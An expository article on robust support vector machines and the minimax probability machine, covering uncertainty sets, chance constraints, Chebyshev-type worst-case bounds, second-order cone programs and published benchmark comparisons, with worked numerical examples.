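# Robust support vector machines with bounded data uncertainty and chance constraints

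## Separating two classes when the measurements are uncertain

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts data points into two classes. It is trained on examples with known classes, such as tissue samples that a pathologist has labelled tumour or normal. Training finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, and a new point is classified by which side of the boundary it falls on. The standard SVM treats every number in the training data as exact. Robust SVMs use a description of how wrong each training point's measurements might be, and find a boundary that allows for the error. Most of these methods date from 2001 onward and come from researchers in convex optimization, the study of minimization problems in which every local minimum is also a global one. Some methods bound the error within a box, ball or ellipsoid around the measured point. Others treat the error as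 random, often with only its mean and covariance known.

### The standard machine

Each training example is a vector xᵢ of measurements with a label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1. The classifier is sign(w·x + b), where w is a vector of weights and b an offset, and the boundary is the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. When some hyperplane separates the two classes completely, the SVM is the solution of

minimize ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i,

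where ‖w‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of w. The distance from a point to the hyperplane is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, so the nearest training points lie 1/‖w‖ away. That distance is the margin, and a short w means a wide one.

Real classes usually overlap. The soft-margin SVM therefore gives each point a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which it may fall short of the required 1, and charges for it:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

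Take w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and b = −1. A point at (2, 1.5) with label +1 has the score 1.2 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.4 and needs no slack. A positive point at (1, 1) scores 0.4, which puts it on the correct side but inside the margin, with slack 0.6. A positive point at (0.5, 0.5) scores −0.3, so it is on the wrong side, with slack 1.3. Since every misclassified point has slack of at least 1, the sum of the slacks is at least the number of training errors. The penalty C sets how much margin the training algorithm gives up to reduce that sum.

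There is a second way to write the same machine, and most of the robust versions start from it. Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, move the length of w out of the objective and into a constraint:

minimize Σξᵢ subject to the same constraints and ‖w‖ ≤ W.

For suitable pairs of C and W, the two problems have the same solution. Bi and Zhang's *Support Vector Classification with Input Data Uncertainty* gives the condition on the cap W. It must not exceed the length of the w found by minimizing slack alone, so that the best w has length exactly W. In this form, the objective is linear and the only nonlinear part is a bound on a norm, which is the kind of constraint that input error adds.

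### Where the error came from

Practical problems motivated this work. In molecular profiling, a laboratory measures the abundance of thousands of gene transcripts or proteins in each tissue sample, and the readings mix the biological signal with noise. Bhattacharyya, Grate and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Sparse Hyperplane Classifiers*, criticised existing classifiers for dealing with this noise only implicitly, and attached an explicit model of the uncertainty to each sample. Bi and Zhang had call routing in mind, where a speech recogniser turns a caller's sentence into text and a classifier decides where to send the call using only that text, including its recognition errors. Image classifiers that work from the output of earlier processing steps have the same problem. Many such systems also report how reliable each part of their output is, but the usual training methods ignore this information.

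Missing values are a slightly different case because the analyst knows exactly which numbers are in doubt. The common remedy is imputation, which means estimating the missing entries from the ones that are present and then treating the estimates as measurements. In *A Second Order Cone programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, Bhattacharyya, Pannagadatta and Smola pointed out that the estimation step yields a covariance as well as a best guess, and that imputation discards the covariance. They passed it on to the classifier.

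Bi and Zhang consider and reject the argument that a standard SVM will do when the same noise affects the training data and the data on which the classifier will later run, because the two effects may roughly match. They call this argument non-rigorous. It looks weakest where reliability varies from point to point, since a standard SVM treats a nearly worthless measurement the same as a precise one.

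Shivaswamy and colleagues assume that only x is uncertain and that any labels present are correct, so their model does not account for a mislabelled tumour sample.

### Robust optimization before 2001

Tools for handling such errors already existed in optimization, outside the study of classifiers. Engineers and planners had long solved large optimization problems with coefficients that they knew to three or four digits at best. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) examine PILOT4, a linear program of 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from a public test library. They took the optimal solution and changed the inexact coefficients of one constraint by at most 0.1%. In the worst case, the solution violated the constraint by 450% of its right-hand side. Under random changes of the same size, the solution violated the constraint half the time, and the average violation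 was 125%. For every problem in the library, a solution that stayed feasible at the same 0.1% level of uncertainty worsened the objective by less than 1%.

Soyster (1973) formulated the first linear program of this protected kind in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*. He let each column of coefficients lie anywhere in a given convex set, and accepted a plan only if it stayed within its resource limits for every possible choice of columns. This is very cautious, because it guards against every coefficient being at its worst at once. Little followed for two decades, and Ben-Tal and colleagues know of only two further publications in that time. Interest revived around 1997. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) fitted linear equations whose coefficients were unknown but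 bounded, by minimizing the largest residual that the bounds allowed. Their method amounts to a form of Tikhonov regularization, which adds a penalty on the size of the solution to keep it stable, but in their version the size of the error determines the size of the penalty. An SVM also penalizes the size of w, so a similar connection between penalty and data error could be found there.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, supplied the general theory and the term robust counterpart. Start with a problem whose data are uncertain, and choose an uncertainty set U, the set of values that the true data may take. The robust counterpart is the problem of finding the best solution that satisfies the constraints for every point of U. For a single linear constraint a·z ≤ β, with decision z and uncertain coefficients a, this means

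a·z ≤ β for all a in U, or equivalently max over a in U of a·z ≤ β.

The left-hand version is usually an infinite list of constraints. The right-hand version replaces them with a single constraint, which is useful if we can compute the maximum. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski favoured ellipsoids as uncertainty sets largely because the maximum then has a simple formula.

Ben-Tal and colleagues spell out the assumptions behind the definition: the decision is made before the true data are known, constraints must hold whenever the data lie in U, and nothing is guaranteed outside U. A soft-margin classifier relaxes the second assumption by allowing violations, which are penalized through slack variables. But the slack is also chosen in advance, and a single ξᵢ must suffice for every position the point might occupy, so it equals the worst shortfall anywhere in the uncertainty set.

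### What a bounded perturbation costs

For a linear classifier the maximum is easy to compute, and almost all of the analysis of bounded data errors depends on it. Suppose the true input is x + δ, where x is the measured value and δ is an error of norm at most r, in the same units as the measurements. The error changes the score by w·δ. For a point with label +1, the harmful change is a decrease, and the largest possible decrease is r‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w, defined as the largest value of w·u over all u of norm at most 1. For a point with label −1, the harmful change is an increase, and the largest possible increase is also r‖w‖*.

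The dual norm depends on the norm used to measure δ. Take w = (0.6, 0.8) again, with r = 0.5. If the errors fill a Euclidean ball, the worst one is (−0.3, −0.4), which points directly opposite w and lowers the score by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. This equals r‖w‖ = 0.5 × 1, because the Euclidean norm is its own dual. If instead each measurement can be off by up to 0.5 independently of the other, the errors fill a square (a cube in higher dimensions). The worst error is then the corner (−0.5, −0.5), which lowers the score by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. This equals 0.5 × 1.4, because the dual norm is now the sum of the absolute weights.

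At this r, errors within the ball can shift a point's score by up to 0.5, and errors within the cube by up to 0.7. The positive point at (2, 1.5) had a score of 1.4 and no slack. Its worst-case score is now 0.9 with the ball and 0.7 with the cube, so its slack becomes 0.1 or 0.3, but it stays on the correct side either way. The shape makes a modest difference in two dimensions, but the ratio between the two maximum shifts can grow as the square root of the number of measurements. With 1,000 gene readings and evenly spread weights, the maximum shift is about 32 times as large for a cube as for a ball of the same r.

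The general rule, for any norm, is a theorem in the survey *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008). The survey also describes how the choice of norm affects the difficulty of the problem. A linear program with cube-shaped uncertainty remains a linear program, while one with Euclidean balls gains a Euclidean norm in its constraints.

On separable data, the ordinary SVM is already robust to errors that can be equally large for every point and in every direction. Suppose we put a ball of radius r around every training point and increase r until no hyperplane separates the two sets of balls. The limit is the margin, and the hyperplane that attains it is the SVM's. *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems* (El Ghaoui, 2002) gives this interpretation of the standard method.

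### Means, covariances and cones

When the error is random, its spread replaces the radius used above. The mean x̄ of a random vector x is its average value. The diagonal entries of its covariance matrix Σ are the variances of the individual measurements, and the other entries measure how pairs of measurements vary together. The score w·x + b has mean w·x̄ + b and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw).

Suppose both measurements have standard deviation 0.5, and w is (0.6, 0.8) as before. If they are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of w·x is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If they are perfectly positively correlated, it is 0.7, and if they are perfectly negatively correlated, it is 0.1, because the errors nearly cancel. If a sample's first measurement is exact and its second is missing, the standard deviation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

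A natural safety rule is to keep the mean score some number γ of standard deviations clear of the requirement:

y(w·x̄ + b) − γ√(wᵀΣw) ≥ 1 − ξ.

With γ = 2 and uncorrelated errors, the left side of the constraint is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 for a positive point with mean (2, 1.5), so the point needs slack 0.6. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski observed that a constraint of this form is the exact robust counterpart for an ellipsoid with shape determined by Σ and size determined by γ, which is why γ is called the ellipsoid scale.

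A second-order cone constraint bounds the Euclidean norm of a linear expression by another linear expression. The simplest example, √(z₁² + z₂²) ≤ t, describes a cone standing on its tip. The point (3, 4, 5) lies on its surface and (3, 4, 4) lies outside. The cap ‖w‖ ≤ W is a constraint of this type, and so is the safety rule for any γ ≥ 0, since √(wᵀΣw) is the Euclidean norm of Σ^½w. A second-order cone program (SOCP) minimizes a linear objective under such constraints. It is more general than a linear program and less general than a semidefinite program, in which the unknowns are matrices. Interior-point methods solve SOCPs in polynomial time, and in 2006 Shivaswamy and colleagues referred readers to free software for solving them.

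### Constraints that may fail with a small probability

The safety rule leaves open how large γ should be. A chance constraint starts from the other end, with the risk that the user is willing to take. For one training point it reads

Prob{ y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξ } ≥ 1 − η,

where η is the violation level, the largest acceptable probability that the inequality fails. Ben-Tal and colleagues trace the idea to work by Charnes, Cooper and Symonds in 1958. Notation varies a good deal between papers (Bi and Zhang, for instance, write δ for the radius and use γ for the cap on ‖w‖), so it is worth fixing that r always means a radius, γ a number of standard deviations, η a probability of violation and ξ a slack.

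If the score of a positive point is normally distributed with mean 1.4 and standard deviation 0.5, it falls below 1 with probability about 21%. The point then satisfies the chance constraint without slack at η = 0.25 but not at η = 0.1. For a normal distribution, η = 0.1 corresponds to γ = 1.28. The mean minus 1.28 standard deviations is 1.4 − 0.64 = 0.76, so the point needs slack 0.24. In this form, the chance constraint is a second-order cone constraint. If the user knows less about the distribution, the same η requires a larger γ.

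Chance constraints are usually harder to handle when the data aren't normally distributed. They are often nonconvex, and even convex ones can be intractable. Nemirovski's *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* gives the example of data uniformly distributed over a cube, where no algorithm can compute the violation probability to high accuracy in polynomial time unless P = NP. Bertsimas and colleagues compared exact and robust approaches on a portfolio problem with ten assets and 300 monthly returns. Solving eight versions with an exact limit on the probability of loss took about 5.2 hours, while solving 600 robust versions, which use uncertainty sets in place of the probability, took under ten minutes. The exact solutions lowered the chance of loss by at most 2 or 3 percentage points. When the returns were randomly changed by up to 2%, some robust portfolio beat the exact one in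 every case. This result comes from one example with one draw of the noise, though Bertsimas and colleagues describe it as typical.

The user may also have the wrong distribution. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that an engineer may know how an instrument scatters its readings around a true value, whereas the constraint needs the distribution of the true value given the reading. With missing data, the imputation model is at least designed to estimate this second distribution. With a noisy gene measurement, it is much less clear how to obtain it. One remedy is to require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in a family, called an ambiguity set, such as all distributions with a given mean and covariance. The wider the family, the less the user has to know. If the family contains every distribution on U, including those that put all their weight on a single point, the chance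 constraint reduces to the robust counterpart for any η below 1.

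## The minimax probability machine and its bound on worst-case error, 2001–2002

An ambiguity set can describe a whole class of data as well as one uncertain measurement. *Minimax Probability Machine* (Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, NIPS 2001) used this idea to build a linear classifier. The paper describes each class by a mean vector and a covariance matrix, and allows every distribution with those moments. The minimax probability machine (MPM) is the hyperplane whose worst error over all these distributions is smallest. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) gave a longer treatment that also allows for errors in the moments.

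Most earlier methods either modelled each class with a density, often a Gaussian one, or fitted a boundary without modelling the classes, as the SVM does. Error probabilities computed from a density are only as accurate as the density itself, while methods that only fitted a boundary had no direct expression for the probability of error. Lanckriet and colleagues wanted to obtain the error probability without modelling the density. *Classification into two Multivariate Normal Distributions with Different Covariance Matrices* (Anderson and Bahadur, 1962) had already solved a similar problem for Gaussian classes, showing how to construct the linear rule that minimises the larger of the two error probabilities.

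Write x̄₊ and Σ₊ for the mean and covariance of the positive class, and x̄₋ and Σ₋ for those of the negative class. The MPM solves

maximize α over α, b and w ≠ 0, subject to

Prob{w·x + b ≥ 0} ≥ α for every distribution of x with mean x̄₊ and covariance Σ₊,

Prob{w·x + b ≤ 0} ≥ α for every distribution of x with mean x̄₋ and covariance Σ₋.

The number α is the worst-case accuracy for each class, so the overall error is at most 1 − α whatever the mix of positive and negative cases. The problem has no slack variables, and the training points affect the solution only through the moments estimated from them.

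### How much of a class can lie past a threshold

Each constraint covers infinitely many distributions, but the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality reduces it to a formula. In the textbook form, the probability that a random variable lies d or more standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, is at most 1/d². A linear classifier's errors on a given class all lie in one tail, for which the limit is 1/(1 + d²). At d = 2, this lowers the limit from 25% to 20%. The one-sided form is also informative when d is below 1, where 1/d² exceeds 100%.

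A small case contains the whole proof. Let the positive class have mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and count points at or below a threshold of 2 as errors. Now take the function

g(x) = ((4.5 − x) / 2.5)².

The function g is never negative, equals 1 at x = 2, and is larger than 1 for every x below 2. Its average over the class is therefore at least the probability of an error. Because g is quadratic, this average depends only on the mean and variance, and equals (1 + 0.5²) / 2.5² = 1.25 / 6.25 = 0.2. So no distribution with this mean and variance has an error probability above 20%.

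The same function shows which distribution reaches 20%. For the average of g to equal the error probability, g must be 1 at every misclassified point and 0 at every other point, so the distribution can have mass only at x = 2 and x = 4.5. A mean of 4 then requires mass 0.2 at 2 and mass 0.8 at 4.5. The variance is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, as required. If a point on the threshold counts as correct, moving the smaller mass slightly past 2 brings the error arbitrarily close to 20%. In general, for a threshold d standard deviations from the mean, the worst distribution has mass 1/(1 + d²) on the threshold and the rest 1/d standard deviations from the mean, on the side away from the threshold.

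Marshall and Olkin (1960), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequalities*, stated the one-sided inequality, noted that it is sharp, and derived versions for several variables. Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, trace the one-sided inequality back at least to an exercise in a 1937 textbook by Uspensky, and say that modern textbooks have largely ignored it. They also describe the theory behind the choice of g, which Isii and Karlin developed independently around 1960 and Isii extended to several variables in 1963. Under mild conditions, the smallest average of any admissible g equals the largest probability that the moments allow.

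For a random vector x with mean x̄ and covariance Σ, and any convex set S, the result in Bertsimas and Popescu's form is

max Prob{x in S} = 1/(1 + d²), where d² = min over x in S of (x − x̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄).

(Strictly, the maximum and minimum are a supremum and an infimum when S is not closed.) The quantity d is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean to S, which measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations. Bertsimas and Popescu also construct a distribution that attains the bound when S is closed and does not contain the mean. In n dimensions, it places all its probability on at most n + 1 points, one of which is the point of S nearest to the mean.

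For the MPM, S is the half-space where the classifier gives the wrong answer. Lanckriet and colleagues change variables to u = Σ^(−½)(x − x̄), which turns the problem into finding the ordinary distance from the origin to a half-space. For the positive class the answer is

d = (w·x̄₊ + b) / √(wᵀΣ₊w),

the mean score divided by the standard deviation of the score.

The MPM uses only means and covariances partly for computational reasons. Bertsimas and Popescu prove that finding the tight bound is NP-hard in general once third moments are given. It is also NP-hard with only means and covariances if every variable must be nonnegative. Gene abundances are nonnegative, so for such data the MPM's ambiguity set includes distributions that could not occur, and its bound can be more pessimistic than necessary.

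### From the bound to a cone program

The worst-case error on the positive class is 1/(1 + d²), and the MPM requires it to be at most 1 − α. Rearranging gives d² ≥ α/(1 − α), so the first constraint becomes

w·x̄₊ + b ≥ κ√(wᵀΣ₊w), with κ = √(α/(1 − α)).

This is the safety rule of the previous section, with κ in the place of the ellipsoid scale γ. The separate letter is useful because a user chooses γ in advance, whereas the MPM computes κ. In the same way, the constraint for the negative class becomes

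−(w·x̄₋ + b) ≥ κ√(wᵀΣ₋w).

Since κ increases with α, maximizing one maximizes the other, and α can be left until the end. Write s₊ and s₋ for the two standard deviations √(wᵀΣ₊w) and √(wᵀΣ₋w). The constraints confine the offset to an interval:

κs₊ − w·x̄₊ ≤ b ≤ −w·x̄₋ − κs₋.

A suitable b exists exactly when the left end does not exceed the right end, which means

w·(x̄₊ − x̄₋) ≥ κ(s₊ + s₋).

That removes b. One more simplification is available, because multiplying w by a positive number changes both sides of this inequality in proportion and leaves the classifier as it was. Lanckriet and colleagues fix the scale by setting w·(x̄₊ − x̄₋) = 1. The largest possible κ for a given w is then 1/(s₊ + s₋), and the final problem is

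minimize √(wᵀΣ₊w) + √(wᵀΣ₋w) subject to w·(x̄₊ − x̄₋) = 1.

This is a second-order cone program, and its minimum value is 1/κ. At the optimum the interval for b shrinks to a single point, b = κs₊ − w·x̄₊, and the worst-case error is

1 − α = 1/(1 + κ²).

In one dimension, with means 4 and 0 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the constraint 4w = 1 gives w = 0.25, so s₊ + s₋ = 0.5 and κ = 2. The offset is b = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which puts the threshold at x = 2, and the worst-case error is 1/5, or 20%. If the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1.5 instead, κ is still 2 but the threshold moves to 3. It is still two standard deviations from each mean, but is now much closer to the mean of the class with the smaller standard deviation.

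The method fails when the two means coincide, because then no w satisfies the constraint. A curved boundary may easily separate two classes that share a centre and differ only in spread, but in this framework the guaranteed accuracy of any hyperplane is zero.

An interior-point solver can solve the cone program in time that grows as n³ for n measurements. According to Lanckriet and colleagues, the total computation, including estimating the moments, is comparable to that of training an SVM. They instead used a simpler procedure that alternates least-squares steps.

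### Two ellipsoids that touch

A constraint with a multiple of √(wᵀΣw) is also the exact robust counterpart for an ellipsoid, so the MPM can be described geometrically, without probability. Each class has an ellipsoid containing all points within Mahalanobis distance κ of its mean. The two constraints hold if and only if the hyperplane keeps the whole positive ellipsoid on one side and the whole negative ellipsoid on the other. At κ = 0 the ellipsoids are just the two means, and both grow at the same rate as κ increases. Some hyperplane separates them as long as they are apart. At the value of κ where they touch, the only hyperplane that still separates them is the MPM, which is tangent to both at the point of contact.

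In the one-dimensional example, the ellipsoids are the intervals from 4 − κ to 4 + κ and from −κ to κ, and they touch at 2 when κ = 2. El Ghaoui gives a two-dimensional example in which the ellipsoids touch at κ = 2.87, so the worst-case error is 1/(1 + 2.87²), or about 10.8%. The point of contact minimizes the larger of its Mahalanobis distances to the two means.

A curved boundary cannot guarantee a smaller worst-case error than the MPM's hyperplane if only the means and covariances are known. The worst distribution for each class has mass 1 − α at the point of contact. In the one-dimensional example, a fifth of each class may sit at x = 2. Any rule that always gives the same answer at that point misclassifies all of that mass for one class or the other, so only a rule that sometimes answers at random can guarantee a smaller worst-case error.

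The ordinary SVM can also be described with growing sets, as the previous section did with equal balls around every training point. *A Unified Robust Classification Model* (Takeda, Mitsugi and Kanamori, 2012) compares the SVM with the MPM. For the SVM on separable data, each class's set is the convex hull of its training points (the smallest convex set that contains them), and the boundary lies midway between the nearest points of the two hulls. The MPM uses an ellipsoid for each class instead. Deleting a training point deep inside its own class therefore does not move the SVM's boundary, but it changes the estimated mean and covariance, and with them the MPM's boundary.

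### Fisher's discriminant and the Gaussian case

Fisher discriminant analysis, a much older method, also needs only the means and covariances. Under the same normalisation w·(x̄₊ − x̄₋) = 1, it minimises the sum of the variances, s₊² + s₋², whereas the MPM minimises the sum of the standard deviations. Squaring the deviations gives a least-squares problem with an explicit solution, and El Ghaoui attributes the method's wide use to that. Its weaknesses, he says, are that it has no clear way to set the offset b and no clear probabilistic interpretation.

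Takeda and colleagues later gave Fisher's method a worst-case interpretation. Fisher's direction comes from a single ellipsoid, centred on the difference of the means and shaped by Σ₊ + Σ₋, which grows until it reaches the origin. The difference between a random positive point and an independently drawn negative point has that centre as its mean and Σ₊ + Σ₋ as its covariance, so Fisher's criterion limits the probability that the positive point scores no higher than the negative one. Ranking the two points requires no threshold, which may be why the method does not provide one.

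The MPM and Fisher's method choose the same direction when the two covariance matrices are equal or proportional. Suppose instead that two uncorrelated measurements each have class means that differ by 4. The first measurement has variance 1 in both classes. The second has variance 2 in the positive class and 0 in the negative class. Fisher's method weights the two measurements equally because their summed variances are equal. The MPM gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first, which yields a κ of 3 and a worst-case error of 10%. Fisher's direction, with its best offset, has a κ of 2.93 and a worst-case error of 10.4%.

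The difference is small here, and in general Fisher's direction gives a κ within a factor of √2 of the maximum, because the sum of two positive numbers is at least the square root of the sum of their squares and at most √2 times that root. The relation is even closer in the least-squares procedure of Lanckriet and colleagues, where each step solves a Fisher problem with each class's variance divided by its current standard deviation. This gives more weight to the class with less spread along w.

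Lanckriet and colleagues also considered the case where both classes are Gaussian. The worst-case constraint then becomes an ordinary chance constraint, and only the formula for κ changes. It becomes κ = Φ⁻¹(α), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This function also increases with α, and the elimination of b, the normalisation and the final cone program do not depend on the formula linking κ to α. The hyperplane is therefore the same, and only the accuracy attached to it differs. The MPM's hyperplane thus also minimises the larger error for Gaussian classes, the problem that Anderson and Bahadur treated in 1962. The 2001 paper added a guarantee that does not need the Gaussian assumption, and a convex program that provides both this guarantee and the Gaussian solution.

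Giving up the assumption is expensive, and increasingly so as the classes move apart:

| κ | Worst error over all distributions | Error if both classes are Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 69% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 0.003% |

To guarantee an error of at most 1%, a user needs κ = 9.95 without the Gaussian assumption and κ = 2.33 with it. If both classes have the same standard deviation along w, their means must be about 20 standard deviations apart in the first case and fewer than five in the second. Few interesting classification problems have classes 20 standard deviations apart, so the MPM's worst-case error bound will rarely be small.

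### Results on five data sets

Lanckriet and colleagues tested the MPM on four data sets from a public repository (breast cancer, ionosphere, Pima diabetes and sonar) and on twonorm, an artificial problem devised by Leo Breiman. They split each data set at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and averaged the results over 50 splits. They ran a linear version and a version with a Gaussian kernel, a similarity function that allows curved boundaries and does not assume Gaussian classes. They chose the kernel's width by cross-validation over 20 random splits. The table gives their figures in per cent and adds a column, "if Gaussian", that converts the linear α into the accuracy that the same κ would imply for Gaussian classes.

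| Data set | α, linear | If Gaussian | Test accuracy, linear MPM | Linear SVM | α, kernel | Test accuracy, kernel MPM | Kernel SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 80.2 | 97.8 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 83.6 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Breast cancer | 84.4 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| Ionosphere | 63.3 | 90.5 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 91.5 |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 70.1 | 33.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
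| Sonar | 62.4 | 90.1 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 87.1 | 89.8 | 86.7 |

The two machines are about equally accurate. The linear MPM beats the linear SVM on three data sets and loses on two, while the kernel MPM wins on two and loses on three. The largest gap, 4.6 percentage points on breast cancer with linear boundaries, favours the MPM. The smaller differences are weak evidence because Lanckriet and colleagues do not say how they set the SVM's penalty C and report no spread across the 50 splits.

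The worst-case accuracy α is below the test accuracy in all ten comparisons. The gap ranges from less than 3 percentage points on sonar with the kernel to more than 40 on Pima diabetes, where the test accuracy was 73.8% and α was 31.2%. That α guarantees only that the error is at most 68.8%, which is weaker than the 50% guaranteed by a coin toss.

The Pima calculation is correct, and α is only 31.2% because the classes overlap heavily. This α corresponds to κ = 0.67, so even along the best direction the class means are only 0.67 times the sum of the standard deviations apart. The worst error occurs only if 68.8% of a class lies exactly on the boundary and the remaining 31.2% lies about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, on the side away from the boundary. Medical measurements are very unlikely to be distributed like that. For Gaussian classes, the same κ implies an accuracy of 75.0%,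 which is close to the test result.

In all five rows, the linear test accuracy falls between the worst-case and Gaussian figures, and in every row except Sonar it is much nearer the Gaussian one. Sonar's test accuracy is 75.1%, compared with a worst-case figure of 62.4% and a Gaussian figure of 90.1%. Sonar has 60 measurements per example but only about 200 examples, so the estimated covariances are poor and a Gaussian forecast based on them is too optimistic.

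Twonorm provides a check because its true distribution is known. Its two classes are Gaussian in 20 dimensions, with unit variances and means 4 apart, so along the line between the means it matches the one-dimensional example above. The correct α is 80%, and the best possible accuracy is 97.7%. Lanckriet and colleagues found an α of 80.2% and an accuracy of 96.0%. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2004), in *The Minimum Error Minimax Probability Machine*, repeated the linear test with the same kind of splits and found 80.1% and 97.9%. On breast cancer they obtained the same α as the original paper, 84.4%, and an accuracy of 97.0%.

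### Equal guarantees and missing regularization

Huang and colleagues objected to the MPM's use of one α for both classes. Forcing the two worst-case accuracies to be equal is unnecessary and generally does not minimise the overall error. They gave the classes separate guarantees, α and β, and maximised θα + (1 − θ)β, where θ is the proportion of cases in the first class.

Huang and colleagues give an example with two Gaussian classes whose means differ only along the first coordinate. Along that coordinate, the means are 3 and −1 and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. The MPM puts the threshold at 0.333, which gives each class an error of 9.1%. Their method puts it at 0.660, where the two densities cross, which changes the errors to 12.1% and 4.8% and lowers the average to 8.5%. On breast cancer data, their method had a combined guarantee of 86.7%, compared with 84.4% for the MPM, but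 its test accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 97.0%.

The better guarantee takes more computation, because the new problem is not concave in general and solving it requires a search over β, with a smaller optimization problem at each step. It also requires knowing θ, the proportion of positive cases. If θ is unknown, or differs between the training data and later use, it is natural to limit the larger of the two class errors, as the MPM does. The case for unequal guarantees is stronger when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as when a test misses an infectious disease. For such cases, Huang and colleagues fix an acceptable β for the less important class and maximise α for the other.

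Minimax risk classifiers, a recent family of methods, also minimise the overall error. Their ambiguity set, described in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025), contains the joint distributions of input and label that match estimated averages of chosen features, each within its own allowance for estimation error. These methods again produce a rule that is linear in the features and a worst-case error probability.

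Unlike an SVM, the MPM does not penalise ‖w‖, and its objective contains only the two standard deviations. Maldonado, Carrasco and López (2019) count this lack of a regularization term as a disadvantage, because such terms keep a problem well posed and reduce overfitting. Nath and Bhattacharyya had offered one remedy in 2007. They fixed the acceptable error rate for each class in advance, which fixes the sizes of the two ellipsoids, and then chose the hyperplane with the widest margin between them.

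The danger is clearest in molecular profiling, where a study may have thousands of measurements on each of a few dozen samples. With so few samples, the estimated variance of both classes is exactly zero in some directions, and the estimated means generally differ along some of these. The MPM can select a direction where they differ, which makes s₊ + s₋ zero, the computed κ infinite and the computed α 100%, even if the two classes have identical distributions.

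## What the bound is worth when means and covariances are estimated, 2002 onward

A computed accuracy of 100% for two identical classes is an extreme case of a general problem. The MPM's α is a guarantee for the means and covariances used in the calculation, and in practice these are plug-in estimates, computed from the training sample and treated as exact. Lanckriet and colleagues noted at the end of their 2001 paper that the statistical consequences of this still needed investigation. Strohmann, Belitski and colleagues describe the existence of good estimates as the method's only assumption, but it is a strong assumption when there are few samples or many measurements.

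### The robust MPM

The longer paper of 2002 dealt with estimation error by modifying the input data, and El Ghaoui set out the construction in a talk that year. Let x̄⁰ and Σ⁰ be the estimates for one class. The true mean x̄ and covariance Σ may be any pair with

(x̄ − x̄⁰)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x̄ − x̄⁰) ≤ ν² and ‖Σ − Σ⁰‖ ≤ ρ.

The first condition puts the true mean within Mahalanobis distance ν of the estimate. The second uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so ρ limits the total error in the covariance matrix. The robust MPM is the hyperplane with the smallest worst-case error over all distributions whose moments lie in these sets.

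For the positive class, the constraint w·x̄ + b ≥ κ√(wᵀΣw) must now hold for every pair in the set. Hold Σ fixed first. The possible means fill an ellipsoid, and the lowest mean score within it is w·x̄⁰ + b − ν√(wᵀΣw). Moving the last term to the other side gives

w·x̄⁰ + b ≥ (κ + ν)√(wᵀΣw).

Now let Σ vary. An error Δ in the covariance changes the variance of the score by wᵀΔw, which is at most ρ‖w‖² when ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ. The error Δ = ρwwᵀ/‖w‖² reaches that limit. The worst variance is therefore wᵀΣ⁰w + ρ‖w‖², and the constraint becomes

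w·x̄⁰ + b ≥ (κ + ν)√(wᵀ(Σ⁰ + ρI)w),

where I is the identity matrix. If both classes have the same ν, this is the ordinary MPM constraint with κ + ν in place of κ. The user adds ρ to each diagonal entry of the estimated covariance, solves the ordinary MPM to get a value κ*, and subtracts ν. The worst-case error is

1 / (1 + max(0, κ* − ν)²).

Covariance error acts as regularization because the variance of the score is now at least ρ‖w‖² in every direction, so κ* stays finite even when there are fewer samples than measurements. Mean error weakens the guarantee but does not move the hyperplane. This result depends on the shape of the uncertainty set, which allows the largest mean errors in the directions where the class itself is most spread out. That shape is natural because a sample mean varies in the same way.

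In El Ghaoui's two-dimensional example, where κ* is 2.87, a ν of 0.5 raises the worst-case error from about 11% to 15%, and a ν of 1 raises it to 22%. The bound is 50% when ν is 1.87, because κ* − ν is then 1, and it is 100% once ν reaches 2.87.

### How far off a sample mean is

For N independent samples of n measurements each, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the sample mean and the true mean averages exactly n/N for any distribution with a finite, invertible covariance. A typical ν is therefore about √(n/N). The value 1.87 corresponds to n/N = 3.5, a far lower ratio than in molecular profiling.

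The correction also matters on ordinary benchmarks. The sonar data have 60 measurements and, in the 2001 tests, roughly 94 training examples per class, so a typical ν is 0.8. The linear MPM's α of 62.4% corresponds to κ = 1.29. Subtracting ν from κ lowers the guaranteed accuracy to below 20%, before allowing for errors in the covariance.

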